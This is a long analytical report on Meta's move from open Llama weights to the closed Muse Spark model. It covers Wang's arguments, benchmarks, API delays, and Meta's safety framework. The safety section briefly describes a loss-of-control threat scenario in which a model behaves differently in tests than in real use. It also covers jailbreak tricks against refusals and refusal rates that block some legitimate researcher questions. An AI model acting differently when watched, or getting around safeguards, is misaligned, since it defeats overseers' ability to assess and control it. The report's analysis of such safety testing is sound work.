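The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*, thought the word "eventually" was "doing a lot of work" in the Axios story. He expected Meta to follow Google and OpenAI by selling or deploying its best models and later releasing smaller, weaker ones for developers. He accepted that safety was probably a partly legitimate reason for this, but thought the main purpose was to protect the companies' most valuable work. He also doubted that developers needed Meta to provide an open American model, since Google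 and OpenAI already did. Meta argued that it could reach people through WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, but Siegler pointed out that Llama had the same advantage and still failed.

Siegler had predicted such a shift the previous July, and the comparison with Google is a good one. But he inferred from what other companies do that Meta's open versions would be smaller or weaker than the closed ones, which Axios had not reported. Two days later, when Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, he added a note that it was not open source, "to start, at least".

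Open-source leaders who spoke to The New Stack, a news site for software developers, were also wary. In *Open source leaders question whether Meta's Alexandr Wang will truly give away its AI models*, critics pointed to Meta's history of "openish" licensing, especially the commercial restrictions on Llama. A more generous license would address that complaint, but some objected to open weights themselves because a company cannot properly assess the risks of adopting a model without knowing how the developer trained it.

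Gizmodo was more favorable to the idea, calling the theory "probably sound". It cited the programming company Cursor, which had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Gizmodo argued that more companies would probably do the same because training a model from scratch is so expensive. Its main doubt was whether Meta's model would be any good. The Cursor example shows demand for open weights, but also that Meta's position had weakened since Llama 3, since an American company had built on a Chinese model rather than one of Meta's.

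### What outsiders could check

Meta had not publicly promised any of this, but Axios' account contains five commitments that outsiders could later compare with what the company did:

- Meta releases downloadable versions of the first models built under Wang. Axios gave no deadline, so a long wait would not break this commitment.
- The license is open source. Apache 2.0 would qualify in the strict sense, but a license like Llama's would not.
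- Meta checks the open versions for new safety risks before releasing them. Outsiders can judge this only if Meta publishes the results, and the tests need to cover the weights without the filters that protect a hosted model.
- Some pieces stay proprietary. Almost any release would satisfy this, since even the Llama releases left out the training data.
- Some of the largest new models stay closed. Opening every large model would break this commitment, and so far as Axios reported, keeping every one of them closed would not.

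## Alexandr Wang's argument for an open American alternative

Axios also reported why Wang wanted to release anything at all. Set out as premises and a conclusion, his argument is:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly build for governments and large companies.
2. Meta builds for consumers.
3. The latest AI should reach as many people as possible around the world.
4. Developers need an open model made in the United States.
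5. Therefore, Meta should offer open versions of its models.

Axios attributed the contrast between Meta and its rivals to unnamed sources, and described Wang's views on wide access and an American option in its own words. Wang's public statements support parts of the argument, but he made most of them in spring 2025, before he joined Meta. He was then running Scale AI, which sold data to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and software to the Pentagon.

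### What Wang had said about China

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory, and he has long described AI as a race with China. In testimony to a House committee in April 2025, Wang (2025) wrote that China led on data, the United States led on computing power, and the two were tied on algorithms. He listed open models from Baidu, Moonshot, 01.AI and Alibaba that he thought rivaled the top American ones. He warned that countries he called "AI geopolitical swing states" would soon have to choose between Western and Chinese technology. He argued that the United States had already lost ground this way in 5G mobile networks because it had not promoted its own technology hard enough.

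Wang asked Congress to give more resources to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and to have the government spread its methods for measuring AI systems to other countries. He did not ask for open American models, though his argument could support them, since other countries could download the Chinese models for free.

Three weeks later, Wang spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the interviewer asked what strategic advantage a military AI system could give when similar models were openly available. Wang called DeepSeek and Qwen "world-class models" and answered that the Pentagon should deploy AI faster and use the resulting data to improve it. Later he said it was valuable for American technology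 to be "as widely distributed as possible", both for economic reasons and because AI carries the values of the people who develop it. But he was discussing technical standards, and a company can distribute its technology widely by selling it. Wang already believed in wide distribution, but he didn't propose open weights as the way to achieve it in either appearance.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper Wang co-wrote in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is harder to reconcile with open release. It argues that no major power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligent AI. A state that feared such a monopoly would spy on the rival's project, then tamper with its weights or training data, and might eventually attack its data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by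 analogy with nuclear deterrence.

Deterrence is less reliable against terrorists, so the paper proposes denying them the means to do harm. States would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and keep "potentially catastrophic dual-use AI weights" away from rogue actors. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including rogue actors.

The two positions are compatible if Meta publishes only models that could not help cause a catastrophe, which is close to the plan Axios described. But then Wang's view of national security limits his argument for access. As an open American model becomes more useful to scientists and programmers, it also becomes more likely to be the kind that he and his co-authors wanted to restrict.

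### Consumers, companies and governments

The claim about where OpenAI and Anthropic were heading was partly true. Both had lucrative government contracts, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. This Reuters story was about an August essay in which Zuckerberg drew the same contrast. Siegler also thought OpenAI was focusing less on its consumer product to compete with Anthropic for business customers, and that this might give Meta an opening.

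Neither company had given up on consumers, though. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated monthly users as follows:

| Company | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 950 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1.2 billion |
| OpenAI | 883 million | 890 million | 900 million | 1 billion |

Meta's lead in these figures is doubtful. OpenAI reports weekly users for ChatGPT, while its rivals report monthly users, as PPC Land points out. ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and grew 12.5% in the four months to February, to about 900 million. Anyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week is also a user that month, so Counterpoint's February figure for OpenAI is probably too low. The totals also count someone who taps the Meta AI button in WhatsApp once the same as someone who uses ChatGPT for an hour a day.

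The claim fits Anthropic even less well. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) tracks the daily users of chatbot apps in the United States. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, went from 1.5% of that market in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. Anthropic was gaining consumers quickly in the same months that Wang reportedly saw it turning toward governments and enterprises, though it could do both.

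The contrast also leaves out Google, which had caught up with OpenAI by April, according to Counterpoint's estimate. Google runs a mass-market assistant and was already giving developers open American models, called Gemma.

Meta depends on consumers more than OpenAI or Anthropic do. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $56.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, so it can afford to give an assistant away. But its paying customers are businesses, and Wang included them when he described what Meta's AI was for. In *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit*, a speech given in India in February 2026, Wang (2026) promised a "personal superintelligence" that would know each user's goals and help with them. He also praised the tools Meta offers companies for making ads, and the WhatsApp agents that small firms can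 set up on a phone in 10 minutes to talk to customers.

### Meta's and Scale AI's government work

Meta also works with governments. Wang told his audience in India that Meta was supplying data in 10 major Indian languages through a government AI platform. In November 2024, Meta opened Llama to American defense and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI. In May 2025, it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to build headsets for soldiers.

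Wang has done more military work than Meta has. At Scale, he took on defense work when it was unpopular in Silicon Valley, and he told CSIS that some employees left over it. He called supporting national security "a moral imperative". Scale won the main contract for Thunderforge, a Defense Department program that uses AI agents to help plan military operations. It also worked on a framework for testing the Pentagon's AI systems, and in February 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute chose Scale as its first outside evaluator of AI models. Wang stayed on Scale's board when he moved to Meta, according to The Next Web (2026), and Meta owned 49% of Scale.

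Meta is not a defense business, but like its rivals, it is willing to work for governments. The companies differ in how much of their revenue comes from that work. Open weights can make military use easier, because an agency can run a downloaded model on a classified network without sending anything to the developer.

### Two meanings of access

Wang moves from consumers to developers without acknowledging that they need different things. A consumer wants an assistant that works and costs little. Meta can provide one without releasing the weights, as it did when it launched Muse Spark on April 8. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported that every version was free, though Meta might limit how often people could use it. Axios also warned that Meta's privacy policy put few limits on how the company could use people's shared data.

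Developers need a model's weights to get the benefits Zuckerberg listed in 2024, such as the freedom to adapt the model, which free use of a chatbot doesn't give them. Wang gave a good example in his speech, though he didn't distinguish between open weights and free use. Because SAM 3, a Meta model that picks out objects in images, is open-weight, researchers at Ashoka University could adapt it into a specialized model called OncoSeg to speed up outlining tumors and nearby organs on medical scans.

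| | Free hosted assistant | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with the app, where Meta offers it | Anyone with suitable hardware and the skill to run the model |
| Who pays for computing | Meta | The user |
| Who sees the data | Meta | Only the user, if they run it on their own machines |
| Who can change the model | Meta | The user |
| Can Meta withdraw it? | Yes | Not in practice |

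Wang's first three premises therefore support a free assistant but give very little reason to release weights, since almost none of the 3.5 billion people who use Meta's apps each day will ever download a language model. Those users might benefit indirectly from what developers build, but the case for open weights depends mainly on the claim that developers need an American open model.

His point about swing states strengthens that claim. A government worried about depending on a foreign supplier has little reason to choose an American chatbot, which the supplier or Washington could cut off, over a Chinese model it can keep. To compete, an American company would have to offer weights too. But Wang also wants wide distribution in order to export values, and open weights are a poor way to do that because anyone who downloads a model can train different values into it.

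### Did developers lack an American option?

In October 2025, *Open-source AI is 'China's game right now'* (Nolan, 2025) reported a warning from Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that China's lead in open-source AI was a problem for the United States and its allies. Midha hoped American laboratories would release new open models in the following months. That April, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had told Congress that cheap and capable Chinese models posed a security risk. He put DeepSeek's most impressive advances about eight months behind the best American work, but China was giving its models away worldwide.

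Download figures support their concern. *Two Loops*, a paper described on longform.social, reports that seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in the last two months of 2025 came from Chinese laboratories. Developers had also made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Download counts are a rough measure because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, but this is unlikely to account for such a large majority.

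American open models already existed, however. OpenAI had released its two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 license in August 2025, and developers could also download Google's Gemma and Ai2's OLMo. The claim that developers needed Meta for an American option is false if it means they had none.

A weaker version of the claim holds up. The Chinese models held most of the top ten places three months after gpt-oss came out, so the American options had not won developers over. Both gpt-oss and Gemma were also fairly small, so an American company that released a much more capable model would have filled a gap. The concern continued into July 2026, when Semafor reported that Palantir's chief technology officer had joined other American executives in calling Chinese open models an economic threat.

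### The objection from the closed models

Even if all of Wang's premises are correct, Meta is a weak alternative to companies that keep their best models closed if it does the same. If developers lack a highly capable American open model, Meta might not provide one, because it would withhold some of its largest models. Developers would then have another mid-sized American model alongside gpt-oss and Gemma, and those who wanted to run something stronger themselves would still turn to China. Siegler made a similar complaint, that Meta was following the same playbook as Google and OpenAI.

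The launch two days later made the objection look stronger. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) considered the new model more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Any developer could buy API access to those models, while Meta at first offered its API only to selected partners.

The objection matters more the further the open models trail the closed ones. Many developers don't need the best model, and the most popular Llama 3 model was the smallest. An open version a few months behind Meta's best model could still have been the strongest American model available for download.

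Meta replied by pointing to its reach through WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. Siegler answered that the same reach had not saved Llama, and the user numbers partly support him. Zuckerberg told Patel in April 2025 that almost a billion people used Meta AI each month, and Counterpoint estimated 950 million for January 2026. Meta's reach had brought people to the assistant, but their number stopped growing while the model behind it was weak.

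Meta's user count grew again once the model improved. Counterpoint's figure for Meta rose by 200 million in April, the month Muse Spark came out, though OpenAI and Google also gained users that month. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), published in September, ranked Meta AI second to ChatGPT among chatbot apps in the United States, with 17.7% of daily users to Gemini's 17.2%. Meta AI's users still spent far less time in the app than other chatbots' users did. The reply was therefore fair about consumers, but it didn't help developers who wanted the weights.

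## Muse Spark arrives without open weights, April 8

Two days after the Axios story, Meta released Avocado under the name Muse Spark. It was the first model from Wang's laboratory and in the new Muse family, and the first frontier model whose weights Meta did not publish. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says Meta also withheld details including the parameter count, architecture and training data. Meta had disclosed the size of every Llama 4 model and described Llama 3's training in a long paper, so outsiders lost most of the documentation as well as the weights.

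### Reasoning, tools and parallel agents

Muse Spark is Meta's first reasoning model. It accepts text, images and speech, up to 262,000 tokens at a time, and produces text. Meta calls it "natively multimodal" because the company built it from the start to handle pictures as well as words. A user can photograph an espresso machine, for example, and get back a tutorial with the parts labeled.

The model can also use tools. It writes a request in a fixed format, software on Meta's servers carries it out, and the model reads the result. Willison (2026), in *Meta’s new model is Muse Spark*, asked the chatbot what tools it had and received descriptions of 16. The tools let the model search the web, run Python programs, locate objects in a picture, and search Instagram, Threads and Facebook posts that the user has permission to see. Another tool generates images, which probably explains why Kahn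 wrote that the model itself could produce them. Most of these tools depend on Meta's servers and data, so they would not be included if Meta released the weights.

One tool starts a "subagent", a separate run of the model that does part of a job and reports back. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement for the general public, gives the example of planning a family trip to Florida. One agent drafts the itinerary while a second compares Orlando with the Keys and a third looks for children's activities.

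A mode called Contemplating uses parallel agents differently, by having several work on the same hard problem. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the system generates solutions, refines them over several rounds, and combines them into one answer. Four agents working at once use as much computing power as one agent thinking four times as long, but the user waits little more than a quarter as long.

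Meta also trained the model to think briefly, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Meta rewarded correct answers but penalized long thinking. A technical post from the same day, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), reports that on some tests, such as the AIME mathematics contest, the model first improved by thinking longer. It then learned to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression", before lengthening its reasoning again and improving further.

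An outside test supports the claim that Muse Spark is economical. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model used 58 million output tokens on the full set of benchmarks, compared with 120 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used 57 million and scored higher, so Muse Spark was efficient but not unusually so. Short answers matter a great deal to Meta because it gives its assistant away and pays for all the computing.

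### The compute claim and the scaling ladder

Meta said its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. To measure this, it trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law, a curve that predicts how performance improves with more training computation. It then compared how much computation each method needs to reach the same performance.

The claim covers only pre-training, not the cost of running the model. Muse Spark did not necessarily cost a tenth as much to train as Maverick, because Meta could spend the savings on improving the model. VentureBeat and The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) both attributed the saving to thought compression, which belongs to a later stage of training. Meta attributed it to changes to the architecture, training procedure and data selection.

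Maverick was easy to beat because it was a year old and had disappointed developers. Meta also claimed a significant advantage over the leading base models "available for comparison". These were presumably open-weight models, because developers of closed models rarely release versions from before post-training. Without knowing Muse Spark's size or training data, outsiders cannot check either comparison.

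Meta describes Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder". The company trains a fairly small model, checks that its methods work as predicted, and only then pays for a bigger one. Mistakes cost much less to find in a small model than in a large one, as Meta had learned with Behemoth.

The technical post offers some evidence that the reinforcement learning was working as planned. As training went on, the model more often solved practice problems on its first attempt, and more often solved them at least once in 16 attempts. If training had merely taught the model to repeat the answers it already gave most often, its first attempts would have improved while the 16-attempt score stayed flat or fell. Accuracy also rose steadily on problems Meta had left out of the training.

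Axios reported that Meta would keep some of its largest new models proprietary. Meta kept Muse Spark closed too, although it called the model "small and fast by design" and had larger ones in development. Muse Spark was the most powerful model Meta had built so far, and that seems to have mattered more to the decision than its size.

### Results

Artificial Analysis, which received early access from Meta, gave Muse Spark a score of 52 on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. Llama 4 Maverick, which does not reason at length, scored 18. The table compares Muse Spark with its three main rivals. The index scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the rest are Meta's figures as Kahn and VentureBeat reported them.

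| Test | Muse Spark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 52 | 57 | 57 | 53 |
| HealthBench Hard (health questions) | 42.8% | 20.6% | 40.1% | 14.8% |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts and figures) | 86.4% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 89.5% | 94.3% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 77.4% | 80.6% | – | 80.8% |
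| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 42.5% | 76.5% | 76.1% | – |

Meta worked hardest on the health result, recruiting more than 1,000 physicians to help select training data. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 prompts from an OpenAI benchmark, and another AI model grades the answers. Muse Spark beat Gemini and Claude by a wide margin and GPT-5.4 by less than three points, but it still scored under 50%. It also seldom declined to answer questions it would get wrong, which is a flaw in an assistant that people consult about their health. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, it attempted 95% of the questions with an accuracy of 45%.

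Meta's headline score was 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. That score depended on Contemplating mode and two tools, a command line and a web browser with several sites blocked. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* give the other scores Meta published.

| Mode | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking (the ordinary reasoning mode) | 42.8% | 50.4% |
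| Contemplating | 50.2% | 58% |

Tools and parallel agents each added seven or eight points. According to The Decoder, the 50.2% score was higher than those of comparable modes from Google and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in the ordinary mode, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.7% and GPT-5.4 at 41.6%.

Few people could have reproduced the 58% in April. Willison found only two modes on Meta's site at launch, Instant and Thinking, and Meta said Contemplating would arrive gradually. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated June 3, announces the mode's release in Meta AI. As Kahn reminded readers, Meta had advertised Llama 4 with the score of a model that developers could not download. This time Meta said which mode had produced the score, and independent results were close to its own. Artificial Analysis measured 80.5% on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions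 about images, where Meta had reported 80.4%.

The model was weaker at programming and at long, multi-step tasks. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, against 57 for GPT-5.4 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GDPval-AA gives models chess-style ratings for office work such as documents and spreadsheets. Muse Spark's rating of 1427 was above Gemini's 1320 but 249 points below GPT-5.4's, which under the usual formula means it would win about one in five comparisons with GPT-5.4.

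A Meta executive acknowledged to Axios that Muse Spark was not a new state of the art and still lagged in coding, the skill Wang had singled out for Avocado in December. Many developers pay for coding ability, so the model was better suited to Meta's own apps than to an API business.

Muse Spark soon fell further behind the leading model. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave the April model 43 on a newer version of the index. Scores from different versions are not comparable, but the gap to the leader had grown from 5 points to 17 in three months, mostly because competitors had released stronger models.

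### Who could use it

On April 8, anyone with a Facebook or Instagram login could use Muse Spark free in the Meta AI app or on meta.ai, wherever Meta offered them. On May 12, Meta said it was starting to bring the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, as well as to its smart glasses in the United States and Canada.

Meta offered developers only a "private preview" of the API, limited to selected partners, and announced no prices. That is why Kahn called Muse Spark "even more proprietary" than rivals' paid models. Willison prefers to test models through an API, because a chatbot may have hidden instructions that change its answers, but he had to test Muse Spark through the chatbot.

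Wang wrote on X in April that the API was "coming soon". In early June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed it repeatedly and had no release date, according to The Standard's *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers WSJ says*. A Meta spokesperson replied that some early partners were already testing it and Meta looked forward to releasing it that month. The Next Web's *Meta keeps delaying the Muse Spark API developers were promised* argued that the model was "a demo, not a platform" without an API.

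Meta opened the API to developers in July with an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1, which Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, identifies as the first Spark model with an API. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* still lists the April version as having no public API. Most outside developers therefore could never build on the original Muse Spark, either by downloading it or by paying for it.

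### What Meta promised about future versions

Meta, Wang and Zuckerberg all mentioned open releases on launch day, with different degrees of confidence:

- Meta's announcement says "we hope to open-source future versions of the model".
- Wang wrote on X that there were "plans to open-source future versions".
- Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

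Meta committed itself to very little by expressing a hope, and to only slightly more by describing a plan. Zuckerberg made the firmest statement and had the power to carry it out, but his words could apply to any model in the family, however small. Meta gave no date or license in any of these statements, and did not say it would release the weights of the model it had just launched. Axios reported that day that Meta planned to release "a version of Muse Spark" under an open-source license, which is a closer link to this model than Meta made in its own statements.

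VentureBeat's quotation of Wang's post leaves out the middle of the passage, which makes him appear to say that the bigger models themselves will be open. He may have meant that, but in the full text, which Willison reproduces, he says that bigger models are in development, then turns to the API preview, and only then mentions opening future versions.

### Developers' objections and the case for caution

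Many developers had built products on Llama and expected Meta to keep supplying better versions. VentureBeat put total Llama downloads at 1.2 billion by early 2026 and reported that some developers accused Meta of "closing the gates" now that it had a competitive reasoning model. When VentureBeat asked whether Meta had stopped developing Llama, a spokesperson said that "our current Llama models will continue to be available as open source". Meta could not take back the copies people already had, and the spokesperson did not say whether it would develop new Llama models.

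Willison objected for a more practical reason. He had valued Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 because they included excellent models that could run on a laptop, and Meta's talk of efficiency made him want an open Muse model more. But Meta reported efficiency in training, and a model that takes little compute to train can still be too large for a laptop. Meta also described Muse Spark as small, which is more encouraging, but never said how small.

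*Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers because Meta had been the leading American champion of open weights. The programmer Addy Osmani expressed the same sense of loss in July but was more sympathetic to Meta. He wrote that competition, safety and regulation push a company toward caution with a frontier model, and he hoped Meta would reconsider.

Meta had clear commercial reasons to withhold the weights. The Next Web argued that publishing a model gives away its technical advances just when a company is trying to catch up, and The Decoder pointed out that Meta's enormous spending had to start paying for itself. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's shares jumped 6% on the day. The jump is weak evidence that investors welcomed the closed weights, because Meta also had a competitive model again and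 the whole market was rising.

Meta also had practical reasons to wait. Wang admitted that the model's behavior had "rough edges", which are easier to fix in a hosted model. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model posed a "high risk" of helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Meta wrote in its June report on Contemplating mode that it did not test malicious fine-tuning because users had no access to the weights. It would have needed such a test to know how dangerous an open version could become.

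## The safety review of Muse Spark, April and May

One condition in the Axios story was that Meta would check its new models for safety risks before opening them. Meta published its rules for such checks on April 8, the day it launched Muse Spark, and described the model's results in a report dated April 28. The model had a "high risk" rating for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were added. Meta still judged the hosted chatbot safe enough to launch, but the review did not cover an open version.

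### How the framework works

The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a policy that Meta first issued in February 2025 as the Frontier AI Framework. It covers only catastrophic risks, and other company rules deal with everyday harms.

Meta first identifies disasters that would be devastating and hard to reverse, that it can trace a plausible path to, and that people could not cause today without general-purpose AI. With help from experts, it then writes "threat scenarios", which describe the chains of events that could lead to each disaster, and builds tests for the abilities a model would need.

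| Risk area | Outcomes Meta wants to prevent | Example of a threat scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Weapons come within reach of people who could not make them before, or experts develop new biological ones | A small group with modest skills succeeds at complex laboratory work |
| Cybersecurity | Cheaper attacks, newly found software flaws or automated fraud cause mass casualties or heavy financial losses | An AI system finds and exploits a flaw that would take a team of experts a month to find |
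| Loss of control | Developers can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment, or monitor it afterward | A model behaves differently in tests than in real use |

Loss of control is the hardest of these to test for, because nobody can list everything an uncontrolled AI system might do. Meta instead watches for failures of testing and monitoring, two controls that many of the possible disasters would have to get past.

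The tests usually use a version of the model without safety measures. Meta assigns a risk level based on the results, and that level determines what the company has to do next.

| Risk level before safeguards | What it means | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | It may deploy the model without special safeguards against these scenarios |
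| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Protect the weights more tightly, and deploy only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development could itself substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and no safeguard would fix that in the planned setting | Restrict access to the weights further, continue development only while the risk is acceptable, and deploy only if safeguards reduce it to moderate or lower |

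A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor, and "uniquely enables" the outcome if it is the essential factor. Meta adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and decides whether to deploy the model based on that estimate.

Some of the limits are numerical. In cybersecurity, testing starts with simple puzzles, such as breaking into a single machine. If a model scores below 75% in every category, with ten tries at each puzzle, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Ten tries make the test sensitive, because a model that succeeds on 13% of its attempts has about a 75% chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten. A model that passes the 75% mark moves on to realistic tests, where one complete and undetected takeover of a simulated corporate network earns a high rating.

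Meta's example for biological weapons is BioTIER, a set of dangerous questions from the nonprofit SecureBio. A product built on a high-risk model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and 40% when users try standard tricks to get past refusals.

### What changed from the 2025 version

The new version is stricter about which models count as dangerous, but more lenient about what Meta may do with them.

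In 2025, the main question was whether a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario. A model that only matched its competitors could hardly do that, though it could still be a material factor in an attack. The old rules also covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones available, so they might not have applied to Muse Spark, which a Meta executive admitted at launch was not a new state of the art. The new rules cover any model likely to surpass Meta's own earlier ones in a risk area, and any model whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations.

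Meta also softened the consequences of critical and high risk ratings. According to the change log, the measure for critical models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta dates these changes to April 7, one day before it launched a model it had rated high. The new rule is defensible, because a hosted model with good safeguards can be much less dangerous than its abilities alone suggest. But the timing raises the suspicion that Meta changed the rule to suit the model.

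Other changes made Meta's decisions easier to check. The company added loss of control as a risk area, named the executives responsible for the ratings, and promised to publish a safety report with every frontier release, open or closed. It also promised a "model spec", a public description of how each model should behave.

### What an open release requires

The framework does not forbid Meta from publishing the weights of a powerful model, and Meta repeats Zuckerberg's point that open models benefit from outside scrutiny. But the tests have to fit the planned release. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who can only send it requests, while for an open-weight model, Meta also has to consider attackers who retrain it. Meta says it will train such a model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it.

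The risk has to be reduced to moderate or lower whether a model's weights are open or closed. This is much harder with open weights, because only protections built into the weights count, and they have to withstand retraining.

A model Meta rates moderate or lower from the start avoids this problem because it needs no special safeguards. The framework therefore makes small or weak models much easier to open than strong ones, which fits Axios' report that Meta would keep some of its largest models proprietary. Meta has to update the safety report if it wants to open a model it first released as closed.

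### The "high risk" rating

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), posted on launch day, said Muse Spark had "strong safeguards across all the risk categories we measured". It did not mention that the model had rated high before Meta added those safeguards. That rating appears in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The post described the report as if it were already finished, but the report is dated 20 days later.

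Meta first tested Muse Spark's knowledge of science that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology, compared with 49.5% for GPT-5.4 and 46.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three did much better than human experts. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1%, so Muse Spark was far more capable in this area than any model Meta had published before. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 41.6%.

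A good score on such a test does not prove that a model would help an attacker, because virologists need the same knowledge. Meta therefore worked with the AI company Faculty on 44 tasks based on difficult steps that would normally stop someone from carrying out a chemical or biological attack. Experts wrote a scoring guide for each task, and Meta called a model's answers at least "possibly enabling" if they earned half of the available points on average.

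For comparison, Meta ran the same tasks on three open-weight models it did not name. It described one of them, Model A, as close to the best open-weight model available.

| Tasks rated at least "possibly enabling" | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and operations | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

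Model C has lower totals because Meta left out the tasks the model refused. The report's text gives Muse Spark 53% on the biological tasks, which must be a mistake, since no whole number of tasks out of 16 comes to 53%.

Muse Spark reached the mark on 30 of the 44 tasks and Model A on 29, which is notable because anyone could already download Model A. The scores are rough. Meta used Model A to grade all the answers, and it may have scored its own too generously. The experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an answer, so Meta did not count those mistakes separately, and an answer containing one could still have passed. But the models had no internet access or other tools, and Meta expects they would do significantly better with them.

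Meta also asked a separate group of biological and chemical security consultants to read some of Muse Spark's answers. They agreed that without safeguards, the model could make an attack easier. Meta gave the high rating because it could not rule this out, but it did not claim to have proved it. That standard is cautious, which is sensible when the tests are this uncertain.

Axios had left open what Meta would compare its models with when it looked for "new" risks. Meta compares them with what people could do without general-purpose AI. Compared with everything people could already download, including Model A, Muse Spark would have added little on these tasks. Under Meta's baseline, a model does not become acceptable just because a competitor has published an equally dangerous one. This prevents developers from using each other's releases as an excuse, but it also means Meta can withhold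 a model even when doing so barely slows attackers, who will use Model A instead.

### Safeguards and refusal rates

After adding safeguards, Meta rated the residual risk moderate or lower. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added refusal systems around it, and set up monitoring to spot people who kept making such requests or whose questions formed a worrying pattern over time. Meta did not describe all of these measures, to avoid helping people get around them.

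Meta published the share of dangerous questions that Meta AI, the finished product, refused to answer.

| Questions about | Meta AI | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 95.4% | 74.7% | 61.5% | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Virology | 86.7% | 47.6% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Human pathogens | 94.3% | 73.6% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
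| Chemical weapons | 99.4% | 97.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 86.6% | 66.1% |

Meta AI scored well above the framework's 80% example. It refused an average of 97.8% of the BioTIER questions across the languages most common on Meta's services. Against five standard tricks for getting past refusals, it still refused between about 93% and 99% of the questions, far above the required 40%.

The comparison favors Meta, though, because Meta tested its own product with every layer of protection running but reached its rivals' models through their APIs, without the extra filters in apps such as ChatGPT. Companies also differ on which questions their models should refuse. Many of the virology questions could come from a legitimate researcher, and GPT-5.4 would answer them while Meta AI would refuse. Meta said it might later give vetted researchers more access.

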